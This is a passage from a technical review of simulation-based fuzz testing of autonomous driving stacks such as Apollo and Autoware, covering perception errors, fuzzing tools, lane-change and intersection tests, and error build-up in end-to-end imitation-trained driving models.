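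For false detections, Kaul and colleagues add up the speed that the car would lose by braking, which is hardly any if the detection lasts for one frame. In one recording, a tracker reported a nonexistent object about 20 m ahead for 19 seconds. The car would have braked at no more than 1.6 m/s², but it would have lost 7.2 m/s in total, nearly all of its speed of about 8 m/s.

Whether a perception error causes a crash also depends on the kind of error. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights, adding artificial errors to the perception output in 9,661 of them. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and angular drift all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift brought vehicles closer together but did not significantly increase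 collisions. Similarly, a constant 3 m error brings a taxiing aircraft closer to the runway edge but not over it.

Harmless errors seem to be common in ordinary driving. Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of detection errors on two large sets of real driving recordings, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The share depends on those thresholds, and it may make the detectors look safer than they are. In one recording, a detector missed a vehicle directly ahead for about 16 seconds, but the required braking peaked at only 2.4 m/s² because the recording car, which was not relying on that detector, slowed down and stopped behind the vehicle. A car that relied on the detector might have kept going and needed to brake harder as the gap closed.

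## Fuzzing campaigns on Apollo and Autoware

SimsV examined Apollo's perception module to find out how missed objects led to crashes, but most fuzzing tools for driving software monitor only the car's behavior. They mutate a scenario repeatedly and record each collision or broken traffic rule, whichever part of the software caused it. Researchers commonly run these tools on two open-source driving stacks, Apollo and Autoware.

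### The two driving stacks

Autoware, which an open-source foundation develops, has much the same chain of modules as Baidu's Apollo. Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe each module's role in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*. Localization works out where the car is, and perception identifies objects and traffic signals. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning draws a path that avoids them, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

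Most of the neural networks in Apollo and Autoware are in perception, though Apollo also uses some for prediction. Most of the rest is hand-written code. Autoware, for example, finds its position by fitting sensor data to a map with a standard algorithm, and it steers by aiming at a point farther along its planned path. A crash in the simulator may therefore not be caused by a neural network.

### How DriveFuzz builds a test

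Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022) introduced the fuzzer DriveFuzz in *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* and used it in the CARLA simulator to test an unspecified version of Autoware and Behavior Agent, a driving program that comes with CARLA. Behavior Agent plans a path, follows it with a simple feedback controller and applies hand-written rules for traffic law and collision avoidance, so it is much less complete than a full driving stack.

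Each campaign starts from a seed, which consists of a map, a starting point and a destination, with sunny weather and no traffic. The researchers made 40 seeds, eight each for city streets, highways, interchanges, intersections and roundabouts. They kept a seed only if the system under test could complete it without breaking a rule.

The fuzzer then adds a vehicle, a pedestrian or a slippery patch to the empty road. It mutates the addition or the weather several times and runs each version. If the car breaks no rule in any of them, the fuzzer keeps the version with the worst driving and adds something else to it. It repeats this cycle until the car breaks a rule, or until the fuzzer reaches a set number of cycles and moves on to another seed.

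An added vehicle can drive lawfully, perform a fixed series of maneuvers, head straight for its destination regardless of traffic, or stand still. The weather has eight settings, including rain, fog and the height of the sun. The slippery patches are invisible, like black ice, so they test the controller without affecting the cameras.

To keep the tests fair, the researchers let nothing appear on the road after a run began, started everything at least a few meters apart, and capped speeds, for example at 20 mph for vehicles and 6 mph for pedestrians. These rules exclude pedestrians who leap in front of the car too late for any driver to avoid them. They also exclude ordinary highway traffic, even though some of the seeds are on highways.

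DriveFuzz checks every frame against its test oracles, which are rules for automatically detecting a failed run. A run fails if the car hits anything, speeds, leaves its lane, runs a red light, or stands still for 60 seconds without a reason such as a traffic light. To test the oracles, Kim and colleagues deliberately caused each of the five violations 100 times. The oracles caught 496 of the 500, missing four lane violations because of a known fault in CARLA's lane sensor.

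### A score for bad driving

When a run breaks no rule, DriveFuzz scores how badly the car drove:

$$\text{score} = -\left(n_{\text{acc}} + n_{\text{brake}} + n_{\text{turn}} + n_{\text{over}} + n_{\text{under}} + \frac{c}{d_{\min}}\right)$$

The first two terms count the frames in which the car accelerated or braked at 0.6 g or more (about 5.9 m/s²). The next three count frames with a hard turn, frames with oversteer (the rear tires lose grip) and frames with understeer (the front tires lose grip). The distance $d_{\min}$ is the closest the car came to another road user, and $c$ is a weight that the tester chooses. A lower score means worse driving, and the fuzzer builds on the lowest-scoring run.

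The choice of $c$ strongly affects which runs the fuzzer keeps. With $c = 1$ and distances in meters, a car that passes 50 cm from a pedestrian scores −2, while a car that brakes hard for ten frames with nobody within 20 m scores −10.05. The fuzzer would build on the braking run and discard the near miss.

Unlike the robustness value ρ, this score isn't tied to one requirement, so it can guide the search toward failures that involve no other road user. For example, Behavior Agent keeps pressing the accelerator while its wheels spin on a slippery patch, then shoots forward when they grip again. A search that only minimized the distance between vehicles would not have been guided toward that failure. But the score can miss a violation that the car commits smoothly. Kim and colleagues note that a car could follow a false painted lane onto the sidewalk and still score well.

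DriveFuzz fuzzed Autoware in three six-hour runs with the score and three without it, to test whether the score helps. It found an average of 19 violations with the score and 10 without it. All 19 came from the same three bugs.

### Thirty bugs, none of them in a trained network

The abstract reports 30 new bugs in the two driving systems and three in CARLA itself, while a later passage counts 34. The extra one is an Autoware problem that its developers already knew about. The 30 new bugs break down as follows:

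| Layer | Autoware | Behavior Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 1 | 0 |
| Perception, including localization | 6 | 2 |
| Planning | 8 | 9 |
| Control | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 13 |

The researchers found the bugs' causes by replaying the recorded messages between modules and checking which module first went wrong. They classified 22 bugs as errors in a program's logic, six as missing features and two as bad settings. They did not trace any to a trained network, even in perception. In three of the Autoware bugs, the software detects a traffic light, stop sign or speed sign but fails to label it correctly, so the car doesn't respond. In another, the car reaches the bottom of a steep hill, where its LiDAR detects the level road ahead. The software treats the road as a huge obstacle, and the car stops permanently.

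Some failures require mistakes in two modules. Autoware's perception module measures the distance to an obstacle from the center of the car, and its planner also treats the car as a point. This is usually harmless on a straight road, but in a turn the corner of the bumper can hit a stationary vehicle that partly blocks the intersection, even though the planner has data on that vehicle the whole time. The collision happened only when the obstacle was between 14.6 and 15.26 m from the car's starting position, a range of 66 cm.

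The absence of network failures doesn't show that Autoware's networks are reliable. One of the two systems compared, Behavior Agent, has no neural network. The counting method also captures errors in ordinary code more readily than network errors, because a network's failure to detect one pedestrian in one scene can't be traced to a specific line of code. The closest case to a network failure is a bug that makes Autoware miss objects less than about 50 cm tall, which the researchers attribute to the logic that combines camera and LiDAR data.

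Some of the 30 failures are ones that many people wouldn't call bugs. In four, another vehicle approaches from behind or from the side and the system takes no evasive action, which the researchers record as a missing feature. Two more arise when someone gives Autoware a destination that it can't reach or that faces the wrong way for the lane.

By the time of publication, developers had confirmed ten of the bugs, eight in Autoware and two in the CARLA simulator. One of the CARLA bugs had made Autoware look at fault when the car ran wide in a left turn and crashed into a building. The recorded commands showed that Autoware had kept steering harder to the left, but CARLA hadn't applied the commands properly.

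### Starting from accident reports

In *Txt2Sce*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025) started from real accidents rather than the empty roads DriveFuzz starts from. They collected 387 reports that companies testing self-driving cars had filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. They dropped the rear-end collisions and used a language model, DeepSeek, to turn the remaining 180 reports into structured descriptions. After merging similar cases and dropping the simplest, they had 33 starting scenarios. All 33 ran in CARLA, and 31 matched the original report.

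The tool Txt2Sce splits each scenario into blocks, such as the weather, another vehicle or a traffic light. It mutates the blocks and puts them back one at a time. Each new scenario therefore differs from its parent by one block, and a developer can compare the two runs to see what the extra block changed. The tool produced 4,373 scenarios. The researchers removed many that resembled one another and ran 1,832 on Autoware.ai, the first generation of Autoware.

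Of the 1,788 unexpected behaviors reported, 1,143 are "smoothness issues", meaning abrupt changes in acceleration or sharp turns. The limit for turning was 10° per second, averaged over one second. At that rate, a 90° turn at an intersection takes nine seconds. A car making an ordinary turn, at 18 km/h on a 10 m radius, changes direction at about 29° per second. Many of the 1,143 may therefore be ordinary turns. The other 645 behaviors are 223 failures to follow the planned route or reach the goal, 185 failures to start, 179 collisions and 58 wrong responses to signals or obstacles.

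Comparing related scenarios revealed specific faults. In one, the car never moved if it started in the opposite lane, even though it was pointing the right way. The car needed to change lanes, so Autoware's long-range planner produced several paths, each with its own ID number. The short-range planner compared the ID numbers of two different paths, which didn't match, and looped endlessly.

A second fault concerns the order in which parts of Autoware start up. In complicated scenes the software took longer to load, so the destination sometimes arrived after the control modules had started, and the modules then waited forever. An extra vehicle in the scene can thus stop Autoware from setting off even if Autoware does not react to it. This makes it harder to interpret the paper's statistic that 91.5% of the failures to start occurred in scenes with an extra road user in front of or behind the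 car. Ji and colleagues fixed the startup order for their own experiments.

On slippery roads, the controller sometimes failed to get the car moving because it applied strong throttle and a large steering angle together, which made the front wheels slide. The researchers also report that 73.7% of collisions happened in rain or fog, and conclude that Autoware handles such weather poorly. That conclusion depends on how many of the scenarios had rain or fog. If sunny, rainy and foggy scenarios were equally common, about 67% of collisions would happen in rain or fog even if weather had no effect.

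The evidence on traffic is better. About half as many scenarios had two other road users as had one, but those with two produced 62.5% of the collisions, so their collision rate was at least three times as high. Ji and colleagues report no response from Autoware's developers on any of these faults.

### Many violations of a few kinds

The 19 violations DriveFuzz found came from three bugs, so the number of violations is a poor guide to the number of bugs. Once a fuzzer has found one way to make a car crash, it can produce small variations of that crash for hours. Tang and colleagues introduced Causal-Fuzzer, which tries to avoid this by looking for crashes that come about in new ways. They tested it on Apollo 7.0 in the LGSVL simulator.

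The tool divides the area within 50 m of the car into 32 cells, made up of eight directions and four distances. At each moment of a run, it records which cells contain a vehicle, whether the car is accelerating, braking, turning or holding steady, and whether there is a collision. It then fits a linear model in which each recorded variable $x_i$ depends on others:

$$x_i = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,x_j + e_i$$

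Here $e_i$ is noise, and a nonzero weight $w_{ij}$ is drawn as an arrow from $x_j$ to $x_i$. For example, a run might have arrows to "collision" from "vehicle behind on the right" and "accelerating". A crash with a new combination of arrows counts as a new kind. The fuzzer also uses the weights to decide which vehicles to alter. In one scene, a vehicle in the next lane had an estimated effect of 0.73 and a vehicle in the oncoming lane only 0.04, so the fuzzer would mostly alter the vehicle in the next lane.

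Tang and colleagues compared four tools on four tasks: following a lane, changing lanes, crossing an intersection without traffic lights, and turning left at one. They ran each tool twice on each task, for ten hours each time. The baselines included AV-Fuzzer, an earlier tool that varies how nearby vehicles drive, and DoppelTest, which puts several vehicles running the same driving stack on the road.

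| Tool | Violations, average of four tasks | Combinations, average of four tasks | Violations, lane following | Combinations, lane following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 7.5 | 5.6 | 7 | 7 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 36.4 | 6.8 | 39.5 | 7 |
| DoppelTest | 42.4 | 5.5 | 77 | 7 |
| Causal-Fuzzer | 98.4 | 12.9 | 110 | 11 |

In the lane-following task, DoppelTest found eleven times as many violations as random mutation but the same number of combinations. Causal-Fuzzer found the most of both, though its 98.4 violations came from only about 13 combinations. The abstract presents 98.4 as a measure of diversity, although it is the total number of violations. The paper also reports a 134% gain in diversity over the best competing method, but that figure is the gain over DoppelTest. The gain over AV-Fuzzer, which found more combinations than DoppelTest, is 91%.

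The comparison somewhat favors Causal-Fuzzer, because it was the only tool searching for the combinations that the researchers counted. The arrows are also weak evidence of causes, because the fitting method assumes continuous noise and the recorded variables are all 0 or 1. The combinations are safer to use for sorting crashes into groups than for explaining each crash.

A new combination also doesn't necessarily mean a new fault in Apollo. In the paper's worked example, the car is between two others and speeds up to get clear, and the vehicle behind makes a bad move and causes a collision. The tool correctly labels the other vehicle as the cause. But the paper doesn't report how many of the 98.4 violations have that label, and it doesn't trace any of them to an error in Apollo's code.

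### Deciding which violations are duplicates

Yang, Zhou and Chen, in *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, use a simpler rule. They count two reports of the same type as duplicates if the reported events occurred less than 30 m and less than 10 seconds apart.

Such a rule counts two collisions at the same intersection as one violation even if they have different causes, and it counts a single fault many times if the fault appears in different places. For instance, Autoware's controller had a setting that made it aim too far ahead on its path, so the car cut across the curb in sharp right turns. A developer could fix this by changing one number, but the rule would count a new violation at every intersection where it happened.

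With its 10-second limit, the rule can match the same crash across two different runs if the times are counted from the start of each run. If they are times of day, it can hardly ever do so, because each run lasts much longer than 10 seconds and the second crash comes too late.

Kim and colleagues grouped violations by the code that caused them, which gives developers the most useful count. This method also takes the most work, because someone has to replay the runs and follow the data through the modules.

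### Five fuzzers on equal terms

Published totals also differ because the fuzzers start from different scenarios and define violations differently. TM-Fuzzer lets a car exceed the speed limit by 2 km/h, and DriveFuzz doesn't. A car counts as stuck after standing still for 60 seconds in TM-Fuzzer and 30 in ScenarioFuzz. Yang and colleagues give DriveFuzz's default as 20 seconds, but the DriveFuzz paper gives it as 60.

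One study compared five fuzzers on Autoware and two end-to-end driving models, InterFuser and LMDrive. Each fuzzer had the same starting scenarios, oracles and computing resources, and ten hours per run. The study excluded tools that depend on the LGSVL simulator, such as scenoRITA, because LGSVL's developers stopped maintaining it in 2022. It also excluded DoppelTest, which uses a simulator built into Apollo. For AV-Fuzzer, it had to use a version that other researchers had rewritten for CARLA.

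Autoware got a reduced test. It ran on only one of the two maps, because the other had errors in its road data, and without the red-light oracle, because its traffic-light module didn't work reliably with CARLA. These are the numbers of violations left after removing duplicates, along with the share of the map that the car visited and the share of Autoware's code that ran:

| Fuzzer | First set of starting scenarios | Second set | Map visited | Code run |
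|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScenarioFuzz | 35 | 37 | 97.1% | 13.70% |
| TM-Fuzzer | 36 | 30 | 91.8% | 14.30% |
| DriveFuzz | 20 | 26 | 90.9% | 13.35% |
| AV-Fuzzer | 18 | 23 | 50.9% | 13.35% |
| SAMOTA | 20 | 15 | 69.5% | 13.35% |

(The text of the paper gives 39 for ScenarioFuzz's second result, but its reported average of 36 fits the 37 in its table.)

ScenarioFuzz and TM-Fuzzer clearly outperformed the other three, but which of the two did better depended on the starting scenarios. ScenarioFuzz uses a neural network to predict which road layouts and traffic are likely to cause trouble. TM-Fuzzer adds vehicles in front of the car and removes others behind it during the test.

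Yang and colleagues conclude that starting scenarios have a large influence on the results. In the most striking case, SAMOTA found 10 violations in LMDrive with one set of starting scenarios and 50 with another on the same map. However, each fuzzer ran only once with each set, and all these tools make random choices. Repeating a run with the same starting scenarios would show how much of the difference is due to chance. Until someone does that, small gaps such as 36 to 35 are not evidence of a real difference.

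The researchers suggest that fuzzers that cover more of the map tend to find more violations. The Autoware results fit this only loosely. DriveFuzz covered almost as much of the map as TM-Fuzzer but found about 30% fewer violations, and SAMOTA covered more than AV-Fuzzer but found fewer violations.

The share of code that runs is even less informative. All five fuzzers ran exactly 58.53% of Autoware's perception code. This would be expected if much of that code feeds sensor data to trained networks, since a network performs much the same calculations whether it detects a pedestrian or misses one. TM-Fuzzer ran the most code overall, but most of its lead came from modules that monitor the computer's processes and graphics card.

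The total number of violations also doesn't measure how serious they are. In the tests of InterFuser, DriveFuzz found the most lane violations, 176, but only 10 of those scenarios also ended in a collision. TM-Fuzzer found 148, and 29 of those scenarios also ended in a collision. Yang and colleagues attribute this to DriveFuzz reusing any scenario that has already produced a violation, which leads to more violations of the same kind. DriveFuzz also never changes the car's route, so it can't take the car somewhere more dangerous.

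### Violations that were someone else's fault

Even a unique violation may not be the tested system's fault. Yang and colleagues examined 100 violations that TM-Fuzzer had reported for InterFuser and judged that 13 were not InterFuser's fault. Twelve of the 13 were among the 34 collisions examined, and in the other the car was stuck behind a vehicle that had stopped illegally. They judged all 44 lane violations to be genuine.

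They then wrote filters to remove such cases automatically. A collision counts against the car if the impact is at the front, or at the side while the car is moving. A lane violation counts only if it lasts at least five seconds. A stopped car is excused if other road users just ahead of it are also standing still or barely moving.

In a new ten-hour test with the same fuzzer and model, the old oracles reported 36 violations, and the researchers judged 22 of them false. The filters cut the reports to 16, of which two were false. In both, a newly added vehicle had made an illegal turn as soon as it appeared.

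The rate of false reports thus rose from 13% in the first check to 61% in the second, mainly because the researchers had started to excuse brief crossings of the line. They counted none of the 44 lane violations as false in the first check, but 12 of 14 in the second. This change alone cut the total number of reports by a third.

The collision filter can also assign fault wrongly. It treats every frontal impact as the tested car's fault, even if another driver caused it by pulling out at the last moment, and never counts an impact from behind, even if the tested car caused it by braking hard needlessly. DoppelTest avoids part of the problem by having the driving stack under test control every vehicle, so that any collision between vehicles involves only that software. Yang and colleagues considered doing the same in their comparison but found it difficult to build into each of the other fuzzers.

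## Cut-ins, lane changes and crossing traffic

Whether a collision was the tested car's fault depends partly on whether the car could have avoided it, which is hard to judge when another vehicle maneuvers. The tested car must predict the other vehicle's movements, decide whether to give way, and brake in time. In Apollo, either the learned predictor or the mostly hand-written planner can cause a crash with a merging car.

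### When a cut-in is avoidable

Suppose a car moves into the lane ahead and then holds a steady speed. Kaul and colleagues' formula for required braking, solved for distance, gives the gap that the car behind needs:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the closing speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes act and $a$ the deceleration. With a closing speed of 10 m/s, a delay of 0.75 seconds and hard braking at 7.5 m/s², the gap must be 7.5 + 6.7 = 14.2 m. At 20 m/s it must be 41.7 m.

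If the other car cuts in only 10 m ahead at a closing speed of 10 m/s, 2.5 m remain when the brakes act, and the cars collide at a relative speed of about 8 m/s. Any software with the same delay and brakes would have the same collision, so the collision isn't a bug a developer could fix. A fuzzer that searches only for collisions will still favor such tests, because cut-ins at the shortest distances are the most likely to cause one.

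The calculation leaves out steering and assumes the other car doesn't slow down after cutting in. The 14.2 m gap applies from the moment the system has reason to brake, which can be before the other car crosses the lane line. If the system recognizes the maneuver one second earlier, it is already braking when the car crosses, and a gap of 4.4 m is enough. Some collisions that look unavoidable when the car crosses the line therefore happen because the system failed to predict the cut-in.

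Testers need a rule for which collisions count as failures. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses a model of a careful human driver to judge which cut-in collisions a system should prevent. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) argue that tests against human reference drivers aim to show that a system is safer on balance, and may overlook situations that a person would handle and the system would not. The researchers instead use the tested vehicle's own braking and acceleration to calculate whether a safe response exists.

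Whether a test is fair can depend on what the vehicle was doing before the test began. Apollo 8.0 needs 31.7 m to stop if it starts braking at 15 m/s. If it has already slowed from 20 m/s to 15 m/s, it needs only another 20.4 m, because its braking force builds up gradually and is already strong by then. A test that starts the car at 15 m/s with 25 m to stop is therefore unfair, even though a car already braking from 20 m/s could stop safely from the same position and speed.

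### Five kinds of crash in Apollo

Li, Li and colleagues, in *AV-FUZZER*, searched for maneuvers by nearby cars that would make Apollo 3.5 crash in the LGSVL simulator. Each of their tests is a timed list of maneuvers for the other cars, which can stay in their lane, change lanes, or speed up or slow down toward a target of between 0 and 41 m/s. The tool AV-Fuzzer changes individual maneuvers or swaps cars between two tests. It favors tests with a low "safety potential":

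$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

Here $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is the distance it needs to stop with the hardest comfortable braking. The tool calculates δ four times a second and scores the run by the lowest value. A negative δ doesn't necessarily mean a crash, since the car can brake harder than is comfortable. After a near miss, the tool runs close variations of the same test. When the search stops improving, it starts again with maneuvers unlike any it has run.

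The researchers set out to find only crashes that were Apollo's fault, which they defined as failing to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead or failing to yield to a vehicle with the right of way. In ten hours on a simulated freeway and ten on city streets, AV-Fuzzer found 13 such crashes. Random maneuvers produced one, and an adaptive stress-testing tool found five. A further 180 hours brought AV-Fuzzer's total to 59, but all of them were variations of the five types it had found in the first 20 hours:

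| What happened | What went wrong in Apollo | Part responsible |
|---|---|---|
| A car overtook Apollo, cut in close and slowed down | Apollo had detected the car but did not anticipate the cut-in | Prediction, and no rule for slowing down early |
| A slow car drifted into Apollo's lane | Apollo failed to predict the car's path, or predicted it correctly and tried to overtake anyway | Learned predictor in one run, planner in another |
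| Apollo was overtaking two slow cars when they sped up | Apollo kept to its original path and drove along between two lanes | Planner |
| The car ahead hit a stationary car and stopped dead | Apollo braked too late | None named |
| Two cars ahead were side by side | Apollo perceived them as one car in the next lane | Learned perception |

Li and colleagues identified these causes by reviewing the runs and Apollo's display of the objects it had detected. They did not rerun a crash with the suspected mistake corrected, so some of the causes are uncertain. In one run with a slow car drifting across, Apollo estimated the car's speed as 0 when it was 4.56 m/s. A predictor given a speed of zero would reasonably predict that the car would stay still, so the mistake may have started in the speed estimate. The evidence against the planner is clearer in the run where Apollo tried to overtake, because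 Apollo's planned path crossed a path that it had predicted correctly.

The researchers hold Apollo responsible for hitting the overtaking car, although many people would blame the driver who cut in. They argue that human drivers notice the early signs of such a maneuver and brake sooner. They also cite an accident report from Fremont, California, in which a Pony.ai test car rear-ended a Tesla that was trying to overtake it and merge into its lane. Such crashes evidently happen on real roads, but the Pony.ai car ran different software, so the report doesn't confirm the researchers' diagnosis of Apollo.

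Only the crash into a stopped car is reported with both speed and distance. Apollo was traveling at 41 km/h and began braking 7.3 m from the car, but it needed at least 8.75 m to stop. Braking about 0.13 seconds sooner would have avoided the crash. Stopping in 8.75 m requires braking at about 7.4 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. Apollo 8.0, whose planner brakes at no more than 6 m/s², needs 17.3 m to stop even from 36 km/h.

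It is debatable whether Apollo could have avoided this crash. A following driver normally relies on the distance a braking car travels before it stops, but here the car ahead stopped instantly. Li and colleagues say Apollo could have avoided all five types through better perception or by taking precautions such as braking earlier or changing lanes. For the other four types, they don't give the gaps and speeds needed to check this with the formula above.

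### Lane changes near the critical distance

A car changing lanes has more control than one facing a cut-in, because it can wait. Li, Sifakis and colleagues used this to build tests in which a safe choice always exists. They tested four open-source systems: Apollo 8.0, Autoware, and the autopilots that come with the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. The simulator gave each system the true positions and speeds of the other vehicles, so no perception network could cause a failure. The tested system also drove the car approaching from behind or from the side.

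In the lane-change test, the car travels at speed $v_e$ on a two-lane road with a speed limit $v_l$ of 80 km/h, and covers a distance $x_e$ of 13.5 m while changing lanes. One vehicle in the other lane is a distance $x_a$ behind the point where the car will enter it, and another is a distance $x_f$ ahead. With $B(v)$ as the distance needed to stop from speed $v$, the change is safe if

$$x_a \ge v_l\,\frac{x_e}{v_e} + B(v_l) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_f \ge B(v_e)$$

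A car travelling at 10 m/s, for example, takes 1.35 seconds to change lanes. A car approaching at 80 km/h covers 30 m in that time and needs another 59.6 m to stop, so it must be at least 89.6 m back when the lane change begins. This standard is cautious because it leaves room for the approaching car to stop completely. If the car changing lanes keeps moving at 10 m/s, the approaching car only has to slow to that speed, and the cut-in formula gives a minimum of about 49 m.

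The researchers varied the two gaps from 0 to 320 m, adding more tests wherever the system switched from waiting to changing lanes. Apollo's results depended strongly on its speed:

| Apollo's speed | Calculated gap needed behind | Calculated gap needed ahead | What Apollo did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 119.6 m | 6.1 m | Software failures across a wide range of gaps; consistently safe only with at least 135 m behind and 165 m ahead |
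| 10 m/s | 89.6 m | 17.2 m | Many safe changes with only 65 m behind, but 15 crashes at 60 m |
| 15 m/s | 79.5 m | 31.7 m | Safe changes only with at least 180 m behind and 190 m ahead |
| 20 m/s | 74.5 m | 50.0 m | Safe changes only with at least 190 m behind and 210 m ahead |

Apollo changed lanes safely in 727 of 2,688 tests and stayed in its lane in 1,067. In another 667, its software failed during the lane change, mainly because it could not find a workable way to continue. In 212 tests, it stopped partway across and blocked the approaching car.

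All 15 crashes happened at 10 m/s with the approaching car 60 m back. At 55 m, Apollo always waited, and at 65 m it had no crashes, so a random search could easily have missed the problem. In each crash, the approaching car ran into the one changing lanes. The study's automatic rule assigns fault to the car whose front makes contact, but the researchers attribute the crashes to the decision to change lanes. Apollo was driving both cars, so each crash counts as an Apollo failure either way.

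At 15 m/s with 200 m free ahead, Apollo began the lane change and its software failed when it had 70 to 80 m free behind. It stayed in its lane when it had more room behind, from 85 to 155 m, but at 165 m it began the change and failed again. This undermines the common testing shortcut of trying only the tightest gap and assuming that a system that passes will also manage with more room.

Autoware had no failures in its 381 lane-change tests, but it never changed lanes, even with 320 m free in both directions. Both Autoware's and Apollo's tests began with the same range of gaps, and the researchers then added tests only around the point where a system switched from waiting to moving. Autoware never switched, so it had fewer tests than Apollo, whose extra tests were concentrated where it tended to fail. Their failure rates are therefore not comparable.

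### Pulling out from a side road

In the merging tests, a car driven by Apollo joins a main road at a yield sign. Apollo crashed in 8 of 1,002 tests, always after starting from a standstill with the approaching car 90 m away. It needed only 59.5 m to merge safely, so it had enough room at the start, but it waited and then pulled out as the other car reached the merging point, hitting it in the side. Apollo merged safely when the other car was 95 m away and let it pass when it was 85 m away. Moving off immediately or continuing to wait would have prevented the crash.

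Autoware crashed much more often, in 176 of 979 merging tests. In 12 of those crashes, the car pulling out hit the approaching car. When the car pulling out started from a standstill, this happened with the approaching car starting 205 to 215 m away, although 60.3 m would have been enough.

In the other 164 crashes, the approaching car hit the one pulling out. Of the study's results, these come closest to testing how Autoware responds to a cut-in, since Autoware was also driving the approaching car. But they don't distinguish a late response by that car from a bad decision by the car that pulled out. The approaching car may have been unable to avoid some of the collisions once the other car moved, but the other car could always have waited at the yield sign.

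### Crossing traffic

Two cars on crossing roads come into conflict only if they reach the junction at nearly the same time, so many randomly placed cars would never meet. Scenic can rule out some of these placements in advance. If a scenario requires a car to run a red light within $T$ seconds, and the car's top speed is $S$, it must start within a distance $ST$ of the junction. Fremont and colleagues therefore discard starting positions farther away, which means anything beyond 200 m for a car with a top speed of 20 m/s and a limit of 10 seconds. The rule ensures that the car can reach the junction in time, but not that the tested car can avoid it.

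Li, Sifakis and colleagues calculated starting distances that would also allow a safe crossing. The car must travel 24 m to clear their junction, which takes Apollo about 5.4 seconds from a standstill. In that time, a car on the main road travelling at 80 km/h covers 120 m. Crossing first is therefore safe if the other car is at least 120 m away and the road beyond the junction is clear.

Apollo went first only when the other car was more than 240 m away, but it still broke a safety rule in 500 of its 903 yield-sign tests, usually by entering the junction and stopping or crawling there while the other car passed. The rules forbid two cars from being in the junction at once and forbid the tested car from stopping inside it. None of the 500 violations was a collision, so a test oracle that checks only for crashes would have passed all of them. Autoware broke the same rules in 321 of 849 tests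 and had eight crashes.

Apollo made a simpler mistake in the traffic-light tests, which begin as the light turns yellow. The yellow lasts 3 seconds, then all the lights are red for 2 seconds, so a car has 5 seconds to cross before side traffic gets a green light. Apollo needs 5.4 seconds to cross from a standstill at the edge of the junction, but it set off every time and was still in the junction when the side light turned green. When it approached at 5 m/s, it always stopped, although it could have cleared the junction in about 3.8 seconds if the road beyond was free.

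The researchers attribute Apollo's traffic-light violations to its failure to account for how long the lights last. This suggests a fault in its hand-written decision rules, since the tests involved no perception network and no crossing car whose path Apollo had to predict. The cause is less clear in the merging and lane-change tests, because Apollo normally uses learned models to predict the approaching car's path, and the researchers don't separate prediction errors from planning errors. They suggest that such erratic behavior could come from neural networks or from careless design.

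The researchers also had to remove some of the normal variability in Apollo and Autoware to make the results repeatable. They turned off Apollo's option to run several tasks at once and forced Autoware's modules to run in a fixed order. Each system can fail in the ways they found, but with normal timing the crashes might occur at slightly different distances.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues conclude that developers should use AI only for perception and design the decision-making with traditional methods, which are easier to test systematically. Their results give this advice only limited support, because Apollo's planner is already mostly hand-written and still failed at lane changes and traffic lights, even with perfect information about the other vehicles. The advice depends on developers writing rules that behave more predictably than Apollo's. For example, having more room should never make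 a car less likely to change lanes.

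## Driving models trained end to end

Li, Sifakis and colleagues would limit learning to perception. Developers of end-to-end driving models instead train a network to turn sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and pedal commands. Some of these models, such as UniAD, still have separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, but developers train the parts together, and the parts pass each other learned numerical features rather than a list of objects.

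Most of these models learn by imitating recordings of a competent driver. Training adjusts the network until its output at each recorded moment is close to what the driver did. The model has no hand-written rules such as "stop if the lane is blocked", so it will stop for a blocked lane only if it has learned to do so from the recordings.

### How imitation errors build up

The training recordings show the road only from positions the driver reached, and each small steering error moves the model's camera away from those positions. This makes another error more likely, which moves the car even further away. Errors in a driving stack also move the car, but the stack's hand-written controller can calculate a correction from any position.

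A simple worst case shows how fast this can grow. Suppose a model makes an error with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in familiar positions, and that after its first error it never recovers and gets every later step wrong. The expected number of wrong steps in a drive of $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;\approx\;\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}\quad\text{when } \varepsilon T \text{ is small}$$

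In a test on recordings, every step starts from the driver's own position, so the expected number of wrong steps is only $\varepsilon T$. With an error probability of one in 1,000 and a drive of 100 steps, the model on average gets 0.1 steps wrong on the recording and about 5 when it drives. Over 200 steps, the averages are 0.2 and about 19.

Real models can recover from many errors, but not always. *SteerVLA* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model, a driving model built on a network trained on images and text. When the model changed lanes too early or too aggressively, it sometimes failed to recover from the resulting position. According to the paper, this was probably because the training data consisted mostly of expert driving, with few examples of recovering from such positions.

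### A fuzzer guided by a neural network

*Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021) introduced AutoFuzz, which searches for collisions and departures from the road or lane. Its four CARLA scenarios have 26 to 47 parameters each, and one simulation takes about 40 seconds, so the tool is designed to avoid running tests that are unlikely to fail.

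AutoFuzz first runs 500 tests, most of them made by recombining and mutating earlier ones. It then trains a small neural network on the results to predict whether a scene's parameters will produce a new violation. In each later round, it generates many candidate scenes, keeps those with the highest predictions and retrains the network on the new results.

Before running the chosen scenes, AutoFuzz alters the ones whose predictions are less confident. It uses the small network's gradient to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the prediction, so the simulator doesn't need to supply a gradient. It then moves the scene step by step toward a predicted violation. If a step breaks one of the scenario's rules, such as a limit on one car's speed relative to another's, AutoFuzz adjusts the step to comply.

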